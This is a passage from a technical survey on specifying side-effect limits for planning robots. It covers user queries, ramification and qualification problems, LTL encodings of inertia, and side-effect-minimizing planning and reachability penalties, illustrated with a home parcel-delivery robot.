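A designer can avoid both defaults by having the agent ask the user which features may change. A feature is a variable that describes part of the state, and a proposition is the simplest kind. Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so Zhang and colleagues look for the few questions that matter most. Until the user answers, the agent treats unknown features as locked and uses the best policy that never enters a state where a locked feature has changed. The window problem remains, because no policy qualifies if another person might change a locked feature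 whatever the agent does.

The first step is to find the relevant features, which are those that the best policy would change under some possible set of answers. The algorithm starts by assuming that every unknown feature is free to change, finds the best policy and notes which features that policy changes. It then locks some of those features and solves the problem again, repeating this until it has covered every combination of the features it found and no new ones appear. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest path crosses a carpet, and the alternatives go through a closed door, with or without moving one of two boxes. The carpet, the door and the two boxes are relevant. A third box and another door are not, because no best policy would change them. The four relevant features have 16 subsets, and a pruning rule lets the algorithm skip 11 of them.

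The same procedure works on the parcel errand, with satisfaction probability in place of reward. If every change is allowed, the best strategy breaks the vase. If breaking the vase is forbidden, the best strategy locks the door. If locking the door is also forbidden, the best strategy unplugs the freezer and thaws the food. If either of those changes is forbidden too, only the careful strategy remains. Four of the eight unknown propositions are therefore relevant, and the robot need not ask about the cup, the lights, the floor or the window.

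If the agent may ask only a limited number of questions, it has to choose among the relevant features. Let c be the set of features that the user would in fact allow the agent to change, and let u(q, c) be the value of the best safe policy after the user has answered query q. The maximum regret of q is the most the agent could lose by asking q instead of another query q′ of the same size:

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big]$$

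The agent asks the query with the smallest maximum regret. For a single question about the parcel errand, the figures are:

| The robot asks about | Worst case for this question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| `vase_intact` | Only the door was free | 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 |
| `door_locked` | Only the vase was free | 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04 |
| `freezer_plugged` or `food_frozen` | The vase was free | 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04 |

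The robot therefore asks whether it may break the vase, even though any resident would almost certainly say no. The criterion accounts for the value of a yes but not its probability. If the resident would agree to the locked door with probability 0.3 and to the broken vase with probability 0.01, asking about the door has an expected gain of 0.009 and asking about the vase only 0.0004. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the user permits each change with some probability p. Their method still outperformed a greedy heuristic except when p was close to 0 or 1.

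Their main experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with ten clean carpets placed at random, over 1,500 trials. The robot had to reach a switch in the opposite corner and had not been told which carpets it could dirty. Crossing bare floor usually carried a penalty and crossing carpet did not, so the robot had an incentive to cross the carpets, but one path without carpets was always open. Before moving, it could make a single query about k carpets. The method found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over the greedy heuristic was greatest with ten relevant carpets and k = 4. With very small k the heuristic often did as well, and when k was close to the number of carpets almost any query was good.

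These results are for a small world where a simulated user always answers correctly and an answer about one carpet reveals nothing about the others. Because a safe path is guaranteed, they also don't cover the case in which the restrictive default makes the task impossible. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses that case with an agent that asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

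### Inferring what the author expected

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, treat the instructions as evidence about what the user left out. People write a reward function they believe will produce the behavior they want, and this belief depends on what they think the robot can do. A user who assumes the robot can't jump onto the table won't bother to forbid it. In this framework, a reward function is misspecified if some optimal policy for the robot violates one of the user's expectations.

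An example shows why correcting the reward is not always enough. One switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state, but the user believes the reverse. The user would reject any reward that sends the robot to the safe state, because they would expect it to send the robot to the unsafe one. Unlike the reward, the user's expectation that the robot ends up safe carries over from their mistaken picture to the real world.

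The method uses a model of the user's beliefs about the robot. A state can't be forbidden if at least one policy that is optimal in this model visits it, because the user would have foreseen the visit and written a different reward. States that no such policy visits might be forbidden, and states that every such policy visits might be goals. The robot then looks for a policy it can actually follow that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals. If it can't find one, a linear program identifies the states causing the conflict, and the robot asks about them.

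For the parcel errand, suppose the author believes that the robot cannot unplug an appliance. No policy in the author's model leads to an unplugged freezer, so the robot treats that state as possibly forbidden even though the formula doesn't mention it. Now suppose the author knows that the straight route goes through the vase but wasn't thinking about it while writing the formula. Driving through the vase is then optimal in the author's model, so the method classifies breaking it as acceptable. The method catches omissions caused by false beliefs about the robot, but its basic form treats omissions caused by inattention as permissions. Mechergui and Sreedharan recognize that people can overlook some of a robot's possible paths, and they describe an extension for users who reason imperfectly.

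They tested the basic method on five kinds of gridworld in four sizes each. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, and even the largest grids took less than four minutes on average. They also ran a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to a single true one. Its policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The method of Zhang and colleagues, run with all features unknown, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because the number of policies it has to compute grows exponentially. This shows that the older method scales badly, but not that it asks worse questions. The newer method was given the model of the user's beliefs, and a simulated user answered its questions without mistakes.

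### Choosing a default for each fact

A designer can set different defaults for different parts of the vocabulary. A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to permit a change, forbid it or ask the resident about it. Let g be the gain from being able to make the change, p the probability that the resident doesn't mind it, h the harm if the resident does, and c the loss from asking a question. Permitting the change is worth g − (1 − p)h on average, forbidding it is worth 0, and asking is worth pg − c. In the table below, one unit equals one percentage point of satisfaction probability, and c = 1. The values of p and h are invented.

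| Change | g | p | h | Permit | Forbid | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the light in a dark hallway | 95 | 0.99 | 1 | **94.99** | 0 | 93.05 |
| Lock the resident out for a while | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | −7 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Break the vase | 4 | 0.01 | 500 | −491 | **0** | −0.96 |

Reversibility matters because it usually lowers h. The resident can switch off a light, but nobody can restore thawed food. Zhang and colleagues suggest a category between free and locked for features that the agent may change if it restores them by the end. They propose putting a feature in this category even if the user would sometimes let the agent leave it changed. This works for a door that the robot opens and closes again, if nobody minds in the meantime. If someone does mind, as with the locked-out resident, the harm is already done by the time the robot puts things back.

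One reason for using logic was to avoid having to put a number on how bad a scuffed wall is, and estimating h for every fact brings that problem back. But the estimates can be crude. In the table, forbidding the robot to break the vase is the best choice for any h above about 4.

With a small vocabulary, an author can consider each proposition separately, and a restrictive default adds little work because there are few exceptions to list. If there are thousands of propositions, the author has to set defaults for whole classes, such as everything fragile. Questions to the user can also cover classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking about just one box if the user is sure to give the same answer for every box.

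## Accounting for indirect effects and unforeseen exceptions

An author can decide whether the robot may change each proposition and still be wrong about which actions change it. In the parcel house, the action `unplug_freezer` directly changes only `freezer_plugged`. The food then thaws because of a law of the house that food doesn't stay frozen without power. The ramification problem is the difficulty of listing all the indirect effects of an action. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives an example of a long chain of such effects. Someone flips a switch and a light goes out, a person in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and activates the fire alarm.

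Suppose the author wants to protect the food and forbids every action that the model lists as thawing it. If the only such action is `take_out_food`, the clause is `G ¬take_out_food`, and a robot can unplug the freezer without violating it. The clause `G food_frozen` is violated if the food thaws for any reason, but it helps only if the planner's model predicts the thawing and the food thaws before the errand ends. On a ten-minute errand, the food would still be frozen at the last step, so the author would need a clause about the cause, such as `G freezer_plugged`. For simplicity, the examples below assume that the food thaws immediately.

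Forbidding all change would rule out the thawing, but it would also rule out indirect effects that the author wants. If the parcel contains medicine, for example, delivering it makes `medicine_at_door` false. The same action can have both welcome and unwelcome effects. Ginsberg and Smith mention in *Reasoning About Action II* that moving a bookcase also moves everything on it and might cover a heating duct.

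### State constraints and the smallest change

A designer could write every indirect effect into the description of each action, but Thielscher shows that the number of laws required can grow exponentially. In his example, one switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb that lights only when both switches are closed. Describing the effects of operating the shared switch in his STRIPS-style notation takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of switch positions, or 2,048 laws for ten circuits. A language in which each effect can have its own condition needs far fewer lines, but discovering one new dependency between facts can still force the designer to rewrite many action descriptions.

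Ginsberg and Smith write each dependency once, as a state constraint, which is a formula that holds in every possible state. For the freezer, the constraint is `food_frozen → freezer_plugged`. To predict the result of an action, their method adds the action's listed consequences and keeps as many of the current facts as it can without contradicting those consequences or the constraints. After `unplug_freezer`, it must drop `food_frozen`, but it keeps facts that cause no contradiction, such as `vase_intact`.

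This works for the freezer because there is only one way to remove the contradiction. Ginsberg and Smith also describe a room with two ventilation ducts, which becomes stuffy if something blocks both. A plant stands on one duct, and someone moves a television onto the other. Their definition then gives two nearest possible worlds. In one the room becomes stuffy, and in the other the plant is no longer on its duct. Each world preserves original facts that the other doesn't, so neither is strictly closer to the original. A conclusion must be true in all the nearest worlds, so the method doesn't predict a stuffy room.

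Thielscher traces this kind of error to the constraints themselves. In a circuit with two switches, the light is on exactly when both are closed. If the second switch is closed and someone closes the first, the constraint allows the light to come on, but it also allows the second switch to jump open. The constraint is true, and anyone who sees the first switch closed and the light off can use it to conclude that the second switch is open, but it doesn't specify which changes cause which.

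The same ambiguity can prevent a planner from detecting a side effect. Suppose the freezer has a backup battery that someone has to switch on by hand. The constraint becomes `food_frozen → (freezer_plugged ∨ battery_on)`. When the robot unplugs the freezer, either the food thaws or the battery switches itself on, and both are minimal changes. The planner can't prove that the food thaws, so if it rejects only plans that provably violate `G food_frozen`, it accepts this one.

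### The Yale shooting problem

A preference for few changes can also select the wrong story when there are several steps. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) presents the Yale shooting problem, which has four axioms. A person is alive at the start. Loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which counts as an abnormality because their being alive does not persist. Every other fact persists through every event unless there is an abnormality. The logic prefers stories with as few abnormalities as possible.

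Two stories fit these axioms:

| Story | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gun loaded | Gun still loaded | Person dead | Being alive does not persist through the shot |
| Unintended | Gun loaded | Gun unloaded | Person alive | Being loaded does not persist through the wait |

Each story has one abnormality that can't be removed without violating an axiom, so both are minimal. A conclusion follows in this logic only if it is true in every minimal story, so it doesn't follow that the person dies. Hanks and McDermott found the same weakness in all three logics they considered.

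The home robot could run into the same problem if it unplugs the freezer and drives to the study, and then a night passes. In the intended story, the food thaws overnight. In the other, which also contains a single surprise, the freezer regains power during the drive for no reason, and the food survives.

*Reasoning about Action* (Vo and Foo, 2005) reviews several repairs. One prevents the reasoner from working backward in time, from the person's survival to an unloaded gun. This removes the unintended story, but an agent that finds a gun unexpectedly unloaded has to reason backward to explain why.

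### Giving the rules a direction

A different repair is to state explicitly what causes what. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) introduced a predicate Caused(p, v, s), which is true if something causes the fact p to have the truth value v in situation s. A designer can use it to write that loading causes the gun to be loaded, and that a switch in the up position causes the lamp to be on. The lamp rule covers indirect effects because it applies no matter which action put the switch there. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) similarly kept the preference for minimal change but required every change to have a cause. In an online discussion, Grünwald objected that Lin's predicate leaves unclear what must happen in the real world for a fact to count as caused.

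Thielscher's rules have the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", where ε and ρ are single changes and Φ is a condition. For the freezer, a designer might write

`¬freezer_plugged causes ¬food_frozen if ¬battery_on`

`¬food_frozen causes ¬floor_dry if tray_full`

where the second rule is about meltwater overflowing the drip tray. The method first applies the action's direct effects. It treats the result as an intermediate state and keeps a record of the effects so far. A rule applies if its cause is in the record, its condition is true and its result has not yet happened. The method applies such rules one at a time, adding each result to the record, until the state satisfies all the constraints.

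If the battery is off and the tray is full, unplugging the freezer puts `¬freezer_plugged` in the record. The first rule then adds `¬food_frozen`, and the second adds `¬floor_dry`. No rule allows a loss of power to switch on the battery, so the record never includes that outcome.

The record is necessary because the intermediate state alone can be ambiguous. Thielscher describes two switches joined by a spring that prevents both from being closed at once. If one switch is already closed and someone closes the other, both are closed in the intermediate state, and the first one should open. That state is the same whichever switch moved, but the record shows which one it was.

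Thielscher gives a procedure that extracts the rules from the constraints, so the designer doesn't have to write them all by hand. The designer must still specify which facts can influence which others. In the freezer example, the power supply can affect the food but not the battery.

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, moves this reasoning to when the designer builds the model. Her procedure compiles effect axioms and constraints into successor state axioms, which give the exact condition for a fact to be true after an action. In her example of a power plant's water supply, one constraint is that if the power supply and the pump work normally and the pump is on, water enters a header. When someone turns on the pump, a preference for minimal change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply is faulty, or the pump is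 faulty. McIlraith gets the intended outcome, water entering the header, by reading the implication arrow in a constraint as causal, so that a constraint can change only the fact on its right-hand side.

The freezer constraint, written in that direction, is `¬freezer_plugged → ¬food_frozen`. Assume that no action refreezes the food and that nothing except a loss of power thaws it. The compiled axiom is then

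$$\text{food\_frozen}(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \text{food\_frozen}(s) \land \text{freezer\_plugged}(do(a,s)).$$

If the food was frozen before the action, the freezer was plugged in, and it is still plugged in afterwards unless the action was to unplug it. The axiom therefore simplifies to

$$\text{food\_frozen}(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \text{food\_frozen}(s) \land a \neq \text{unplug\_freezer}.$$

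The thawing now has the same form as a direct effect, so the planner doesn't have to derive it, and anyone reading the axiom can see that unplugging the freezer thaws the food. The procedure requires dependencies without loops, which excludes the two switches with the spring. Like Reiter's method, it assumes that the effect axioms are complete, but it also assumes this of the constraints.

No method makes up for a dependency that the designer doesn't know about. In *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2010), an agent believes that buying a coffee never stops other people from using the coffee machine. Then the customer ahead of it buys one and the machine goes out of order, perhaps because the coffee powder has run out. The agent has to revise its model of what buying does.

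The designer also has to decide whether each constraint produces effects or prevents actions. *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (McIlraith, 1997) offers guidelines for sorting constraints but no provably correct method. Ginsberg and Smith discuss the constraint that two objects can't be in the same place. If a robot arm tries to put a block where something already is, this constraint doesn't determine whether the obstacle stops the move or a powerful arm squashes it or knocks it aside. Similarly, a vase in the parcel robot's way may just be a nuisance that stops the robot, or the robot may knock it aside, which is a side effect.

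### Exceptions that nobody listed

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing all the conditions under which an action works or a rule applies. In the standard example, which Ginsberg and Smith credit to John McCarthy, turning the key starts a car only if there is petrol in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and there is no potato in the tailpipe. They point out that the model's language may be unable to express some of these conditions, that there may be too many to write down, and that checking them all may take too long. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, adds that a check can go out of date, since something could clog the tailpipe while the driver walks to the front of the car.

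The usual answer is to assume that nothing prevents an action unless there is evidence that something does. Thielscher shows that simply minimizing the number of failures has the same flaw here as in the Yale shooting problem. In his example, someone puts a potato in a car's tailpipe and then turns the key. We expect one failure, which is that the engine doesn't start. But there is also only one failure if the potato unexpectedly turns out to be too heavy to lift, because the tailpipe then stays clear and the engine starts. Thielscher instead treats "this action is blocked" as an ordinary fact that is initially false by default and changes later only if something causes it to.

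In an MDP, a probability can replace the list of exceptions. If starting the car fails one time in a hundred, the designer can give it a success probability of 0.99 without knowing why it fails. This works less well if the obstacle persists. With a potato in the tailpipe, every attempt fails, but a model that treats attempts as independent still gives the next one a 0.99 chance of success.

An exception can also affect just one of an action's effects. In an example from Vo and Foo, someone fires a gun, which makes a loud noise and empties the cartridge, but the victim survives because of a bullet-proof jacket. The absence of a jacket should not be a precondition for firing the gun, since the noise occurs either way.

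Norms have exceptions too. Suppose the author of the parcel formula adds `G ¬in_bedroom` for the resident's privacy. If there is a fire at night, the formula forbids the robot from going in to wake the resident. The author can change the clause to `G (in_bedroom → fire)`, which allows the robot to be in the bedroom only during a fire. The new clause still keeps the robot out if the resident has collapsed or a pipe has burst, and it lets the robot in when firefighters are already there and need the space. Other logics let exceptions override rules, which makes such norms easier to write, but someone still has to supply the exceptions.

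Assuming that a norm has no further exceptions is riskier than assuming this about an action. A driver whose car doesn't start notices that the assumption was wrong. But a robot that waits outside the bedroom during a fire still satisfies the clause that keeps it out, so checking the run against the formula doesn't reveal the missing exception.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a milder case from Boston, where self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move out of the street. Avoiding obstacles was the right goal, but the cars' programming lacked the fact that edging forward can startle the birds, which engineers later added. The problem was also easy to spot because the cars stayed stopped.

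### Facts for which the model has no symbol

The exception for fires requires a proposition `fire`, which is not among the robot's ten. Learning a model from data instead of building it by hand can supply more symbols, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that this has both a drawback and a benefit.

People may omit more from their goals when they use a learned model. Researchers who build a model by hand usually develop it together with the goal, so they know what it represents. Someone who receives a learned model may not know most of its propositions. The parcel formula leaves eight of ten propositions open, but with a vocabulary of 1,000 it would leave 998 open. But the learned propositions also let a program search a plan's predicted results, before the robot moves, for changes that the goal doesn't specify. Without a symbol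 for the vase, the robot could still break it, but the search couldn't find the damage.

Klassen and colleagues list six reasons why a goal might omit a side effect. The table applies them to the parcel errand and indicates whether a larger vocabulary would help.

| Reason for the omission | Example | Would a larger vocabulary help? |
|---|---|---|
| The author doesn't realize that the side effect can happen | Never imagines the robot hitting the vase | Yes, if a program reports the predicted damage |
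| The author misunderstands a proposition | Thinks `floor_dry` covers the whole house, but it covers only the hallway | No, since the author could misread new propositions too |
| The author doesn't know that a proposition exists | Has never seen `food_frozen` | No, it makes this more likely, though a program could still report the thawing |
| The model has no proposition for the side effect | No symbol for scratches on the floor | Yes, if it includes scratches |
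| The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible | Predicts that the vase survives every collision | No, because the prediction is wrong |
| The author expects common sense | Assumes that no robot would break a vase | Partly, since a program could report the damage but might not know that it matters |

One paper gives the example of a robot truck that has to reach a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The model represents whether each square is contaminated, so a planner can work out that cleaning a few squares lets the animals through. Without those facts, driving straight to the factory would look harmless. The researchers built this domain by hand and chose which facts about oil to include. The paper argues a position and doesn't test learned models, so it remains unclear whether such models will represent the facts that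 matter.

A program that learns its own propositions from images might keep only those that help with its task, so Klassen and colleagues urge researchers to learn more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires. They also describe a planner that offers several different plans and lets the user pick one, so that people can contribute knowledge the model lacks. A user who knows that the floor scratches easily can reject a plan that drags a parcel across it, even if the model has no symbol for scratches. Comparing plans takes effort, though, and people won't always have time for it.

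*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* attributes many side effects to incomplete models and lists the ramification and qualification problems among the reasons for this incompleteness. For example, a self-driving car may speed through a puddle and splash pedestrians because its model covers travel time but not how unpleasant it is to get wet. Other gaps appear only when people use a product in a new setting. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after its maker began selling the machines in Asia.

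Even with a symbol for a harm, a robot may not know to avoid it. The same article points out that a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without recognizing that the scratch is undesirable. The robot still needs a clause in its specification, or feedback from people, to learn to avoid scratches.

### Two checks for an author

The first check is to trace what could make each protected fact false. For `food_frozen`, the author asks what could thaw the food, such as a loss of power or an open freezer door, and then what could cause each of those. Power could fail because the robot pulls the plug, or because its charger overloads the circuit and trips the breaker. The author continues until every branch ends in a robot action or an event outside the robot's control, and then compares the result with the model. If the model doesn't predict that tripping the breaker thaws the food,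 it lacks a causal rule, and `G food_frozen` won't keep the planner from overloading the circuit. If a harm would occur only after the errand ends, the author needs a clause about an earlier event in the causal chain.

The author should also work out what else changes when the goal is achieved. Moving the parcel moves the medicine inside it, so the specification has to leave `medicine_at_door` free to change.

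The other check is to list possible harms without looking at the model's vocabulary, and then mark the ones it has no symbol for. For the parcel errand, these might include scratches on the floor and noise that wakes a baby. Asking people who live in the house helps, since a designer from a household where nobody sleeps on the floor might not think of a vacuum cleaner catching someone's hair. If a sensor can detect the harm, the author can add a proposition for it. Otherwise the author can restrict something that the model already represents. If the model has propositions for night-time and for driving, `G ¬(night ∧ driving)` prevents the robot from waking the baby with its motor at night, though it also rules out quiet driving and urgent deliveries at night.

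## Writing limits on change into the specification

Once an author knows which facts the robot should leave alone, they still have to write those limits into the specification. They can choose between several encodings, which differ in how much change they forbid. In the formulas below, the last state of an errand repeats forever, so X always has a next step to refer to.

### Four encodings

The strictest encoding is hard inertia, which forbids a fact to change at any step:

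`G (vase_intact → X vase_intact)`

This clause works in only one direction: it allows a broken vase to be mended but forbids breaking an intact one. If both directions matter, as with the door, the author can write `G (door_locked ↔ X door_locked)`. Each protected fact needs one short clause, however many actions the robot has. The automaton that tracks the formula can grow much faster than the formula, because it must store the current value of every protected fact, and each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. An author who knows the state at the start of the errand can avoid this growth by using the clauses of the restrictive default, such as `G vase_intact`. The automaton then only has to record whether any clause has failed.

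Like the restrictive default, hard inertia wrongly forbids necessary changes, such as switching on a light, and changes made by other people. The planner can therefore raise the satisfaction probability by stopping people from changing things. Suppose the resident opens the window during 20% of errands. If the formula requires the window to stay shut, the careful strategy's satisfaction probability falls from 0.95 to 0.76. If parking the robot in front of the window to block the resident raises that probability to 0.90, the planner will choose to do so.

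A weaker encoding is licensed change, in which a fact may change only if a listed cause occurs:

`G ((¬window_open ∧ X window_open) → resident_at_window)`

Each clause now lists causes, so the formula grows with the number of fact-cause pairs, and the labelling function needs a proposition for each cause. A clause wrongly forbids any change whose cause the author forgot, such as a gust of wind blowing the window open. The window clause also wrongly allows the robot to open the window while the resident is standing there. A proposition such as `resident_opens_window` would be better, if the sensors can detect who opened it.

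Default inertia lets the author state once that a fact normally persists and put the causes of change in separate rules. *On the complexity of Temporal Equilibrium Logic* (2015) points out that LTL does not accommodate this kind of default reasoning, whereas temporal equilibrium logic does. A rule for the vase could be

`G ((vase_intact ∧ ¬X vase_broken) → X vase_intact)`

In LTL, this rule lets the vase break for no reason, since a run in which `vase_broken` becomes true satisfies it. In temporal equilibrium logic, ¬ means "there is no reason to conclude that", and the only runs allowed are, roughly, those in which every true proposition follows from some rule. If the only rule about breakage is that striking the vase breaks it, the vase stays whole until something strikes it. *Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) shows that the runs allowed are always a subset of those that LTL allows.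 Like a successor state axiom, default inertia describes the house but doesn't forbid the robot to strike the vase.

Restoration constrains only the end of the errand:

`G (errand_over → (vase_intact ∧ freezer_plugged ∧ ¬door_locked ∧ ¬window_open))`

This adds one proposition for each protected fact, plus one that marks the end. It permits temporary changes, such as locking the resident out for ten minutes, but it wrongly requires the robot to undo other people's changes. If the resident opens the window during the errand, the robot has to shut it again.

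The last encoding counts the facts whose final values differ from their initial values, and a formula can cap this count. To allow at most k changes among n facts, the author can write one clause for every set of k + 1 facts, stating that at least one of them is unchanged. This takes 28 clauses for eight facts and a limit of one change, but 3,921,225 for 100 facts and a limit of three. Extra propositions that work as a counter make the formula much shorter.

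A cap of one changed fact rules out unplugging the freezer, which changes two, but still allows the robot to break the vase. A cap of zero allows only the careful strategy, and on a dark evening when the robot needs the light, it allows no strategy at all. The author wants as few changes as possible, and the minimum depends on the house.

### Why a formula cannot ask for as little change as possible

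Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give a run the value 1 if it satisfies an LTL formula and 0 if it doesn't. Two runs that satisfy the formula therefore count the same, even if one leaves the house untouched and the other thaws the food.

Writing a different formula doesn't solve the problem. In a house without chance events, suppose the robot has three plans for delivering the parcel, which change zero, one and two facts, and the person writing the specification prefers fewer changes. Any formula is either true or false of each plan's run, so it sorts the plans into at most two groups and can't rank all three. In a house with chance events, the probability of satisfying a formula can fall between zero and one, but it measures how often the formula comes true rather than how much the robot changes.

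Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives by which rankings of policies each can express. They proved, for example, that LTL and reward machines (reward functions with a finite memory) can each express a task that the other cannot. They argue that no formalism both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimize with current techniques.

An author can keep the formula and subtract a penalty λ for each changed fact, except those the task asks to change. The table applies two values of λ to the parcel errand.

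| Strategy | Satisfaction probability | Changed facts | Value with λ = 0.02 | Value with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the vase | 0.99 | 1 | **0.97** | 0.94 |
| Lock the resident out | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Unplug the freezer | 0.97 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Go round the vase and wait | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | **0.95** |

The careful strategy is best if λ is above 0.04. On the dark evening, every strategy changes one more fact and loses another λ, but delivering the parcel is still better than staying at the door unless λ exceeds 0.95. Using the count only to break ties would not help, because driving through the vase has a higher satisfaction probability than any other strategy. The author could instead set a minimum satisfaction probability and choose the policy with the fewest changes among those that reach it.

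*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also favors a penalty over a prohibition. If an agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it can't make an omelette, however much the user wants one, because nobody can put the eggs back together. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

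### Finding the plan with the fewest side effects

Klassen and colleagues show how to get an ordinary planner to minimize side effects. They call a plan fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal changes fewer facts that the goal doesn't mention ("fluent" is the planning term for a proposition). To find such a plan, they translate the problem into one in which some actions have costs.

The robot's ordinary actions carry no penalty. Once the goal is true, the robot can take a new action called `end`, after which it can no longer use its ordinary actions. The planner must then check off every fact that the goal doesn't mention, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed from its initial value. The new goal requires all of these checks, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one with the fewest side effects.

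In the earlier STRIPS example, the three-step plan through the vase leaves three facts changed: the robot is no longer at the door, it is in the study, and the vase is broken. The route through the kitchen leaves only two facts changed, so the planner selects it despite the extra step. If the model also allowed the robot to drive back to the door, the plan with the fewest changes would include the return trip, because changes to the robot's position count like any others.

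A simple count doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so Klassen and colleagues also consider how a plan affects others who share the environment. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could reach some goal before and now can't. It has a policy side effect if the other agent can no longer reach the goal by following a particular policy. Suppose the robot leaves the hallway door locked and the resident has no key. If there is no other way to the front door, the resident can't get there, which is a goal side effect. If the resident can go round through the garden, only their usual route is blocked, which is a policy side effect.

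The designer supplies a list of possible goals with weights, and a plan's goal side-effect score is the total weight of the goals it blocks. A weight can represent how likely someone is to pursue the goal next, or how important it is to keep the goal available. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible goal side-effect score, and a policy-preserving plan has the lowest possible policy side-effect score.

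The Canadian wildlife example, in which a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, shows how the scores differ. The beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon a fountain. If each goal has a weight of 1, driving straight to the factory has a goal side-effect score of 3, because the oil blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that does so has a goal side-effect score of 1, because the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon the fountain. The plan's policy side-effect score is 2, because oil still covers the raccoon's original path and the raccoon has to find another.

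The translations for these scores also use free and costly ticks. For a policy side effect, the planner works backward through the other agent's plan and gives a free tick if some remaining part of it still leads to the goal. For a goal side effect, the planner saves a copy of the final state, looks for a plan on the other agent's behalf, and then restores the copy before the next goal. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost plans in all three translations are exactly those with the best scores.

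The experiments used the wildlife problem and adapted versions of three standard planning domains, in which aircraft transport people, robots paint floor tiles and hoists store crates. The table totals the results for ten problems, leaving out two more that only add irrelevant objects to a crate problem.

| Kind of plan | Changed facts | Policies blocked, out of 52 | Goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
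| Ordinary | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts helped other agents only a little. In one floor-painting problem it harmed them, because the fluent-preserving plan blocked one goal while the ordinary plan blocked none. Klassen and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the domains, which they chose because agents there can seriously interfere with each other.

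Avoiding side effects also took much longer. The planner found each ordinary plan in about half a second but took 14 to 97 seconds to find each goal-preserving plan. Tripling the number of objects in one crate problem, without changing the task, raised the time to find a fluent-preserving plan from 7 to 163.5 seconds.

The scores cover only the next goal someone pursues, and only if that goal is on the list. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could disrupt unlisted goals to preserve the listed ones. They also assume that nobody else acts until the robot has finished, so temporary obstructions don't affect the scores.

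### When the robot resists other people's changes

Amodei and colleagues call penalizing the distance between the current state and the initial state a "very naive approach". An agent with this penalty would also resist changes caused by nature or other agents, as the robot parked in front of the window did. Klassen and colleagues note that this flaw is less noticeable in classical planning, which usually assumes that only the planner's actions change anything.

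Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a gridworld sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer while the agent has to walk to a goal square. The agent can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it disturbs the dish. Agents with a relative reachability penalty, which measures lost options, learned to take the dish off the belt when the penalty compared the current state with the starting state.

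Their remedy first splits the penalty into a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the current state s deviates from it. At every step the agent receives its task reward minus β · d(s; s′), where β sets the weight of the penalty. One possible baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that state the customer has also eaten the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by taking it away.

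For the measure, one option is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states x in the set S:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

Here R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 otherwise. The penalty then counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

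If we ignore everything in a room except two vases that nobody can mend, there are four states, because each vase is either whole or broken. An agent that has broken neither vase can still reach all four. After breaking one it can reach two, which gives a penalty of 0.5, and after breaking both it can reach only the current state, which gives 0.75. With more vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty rises with every broken vase, but the tenth adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help with this.

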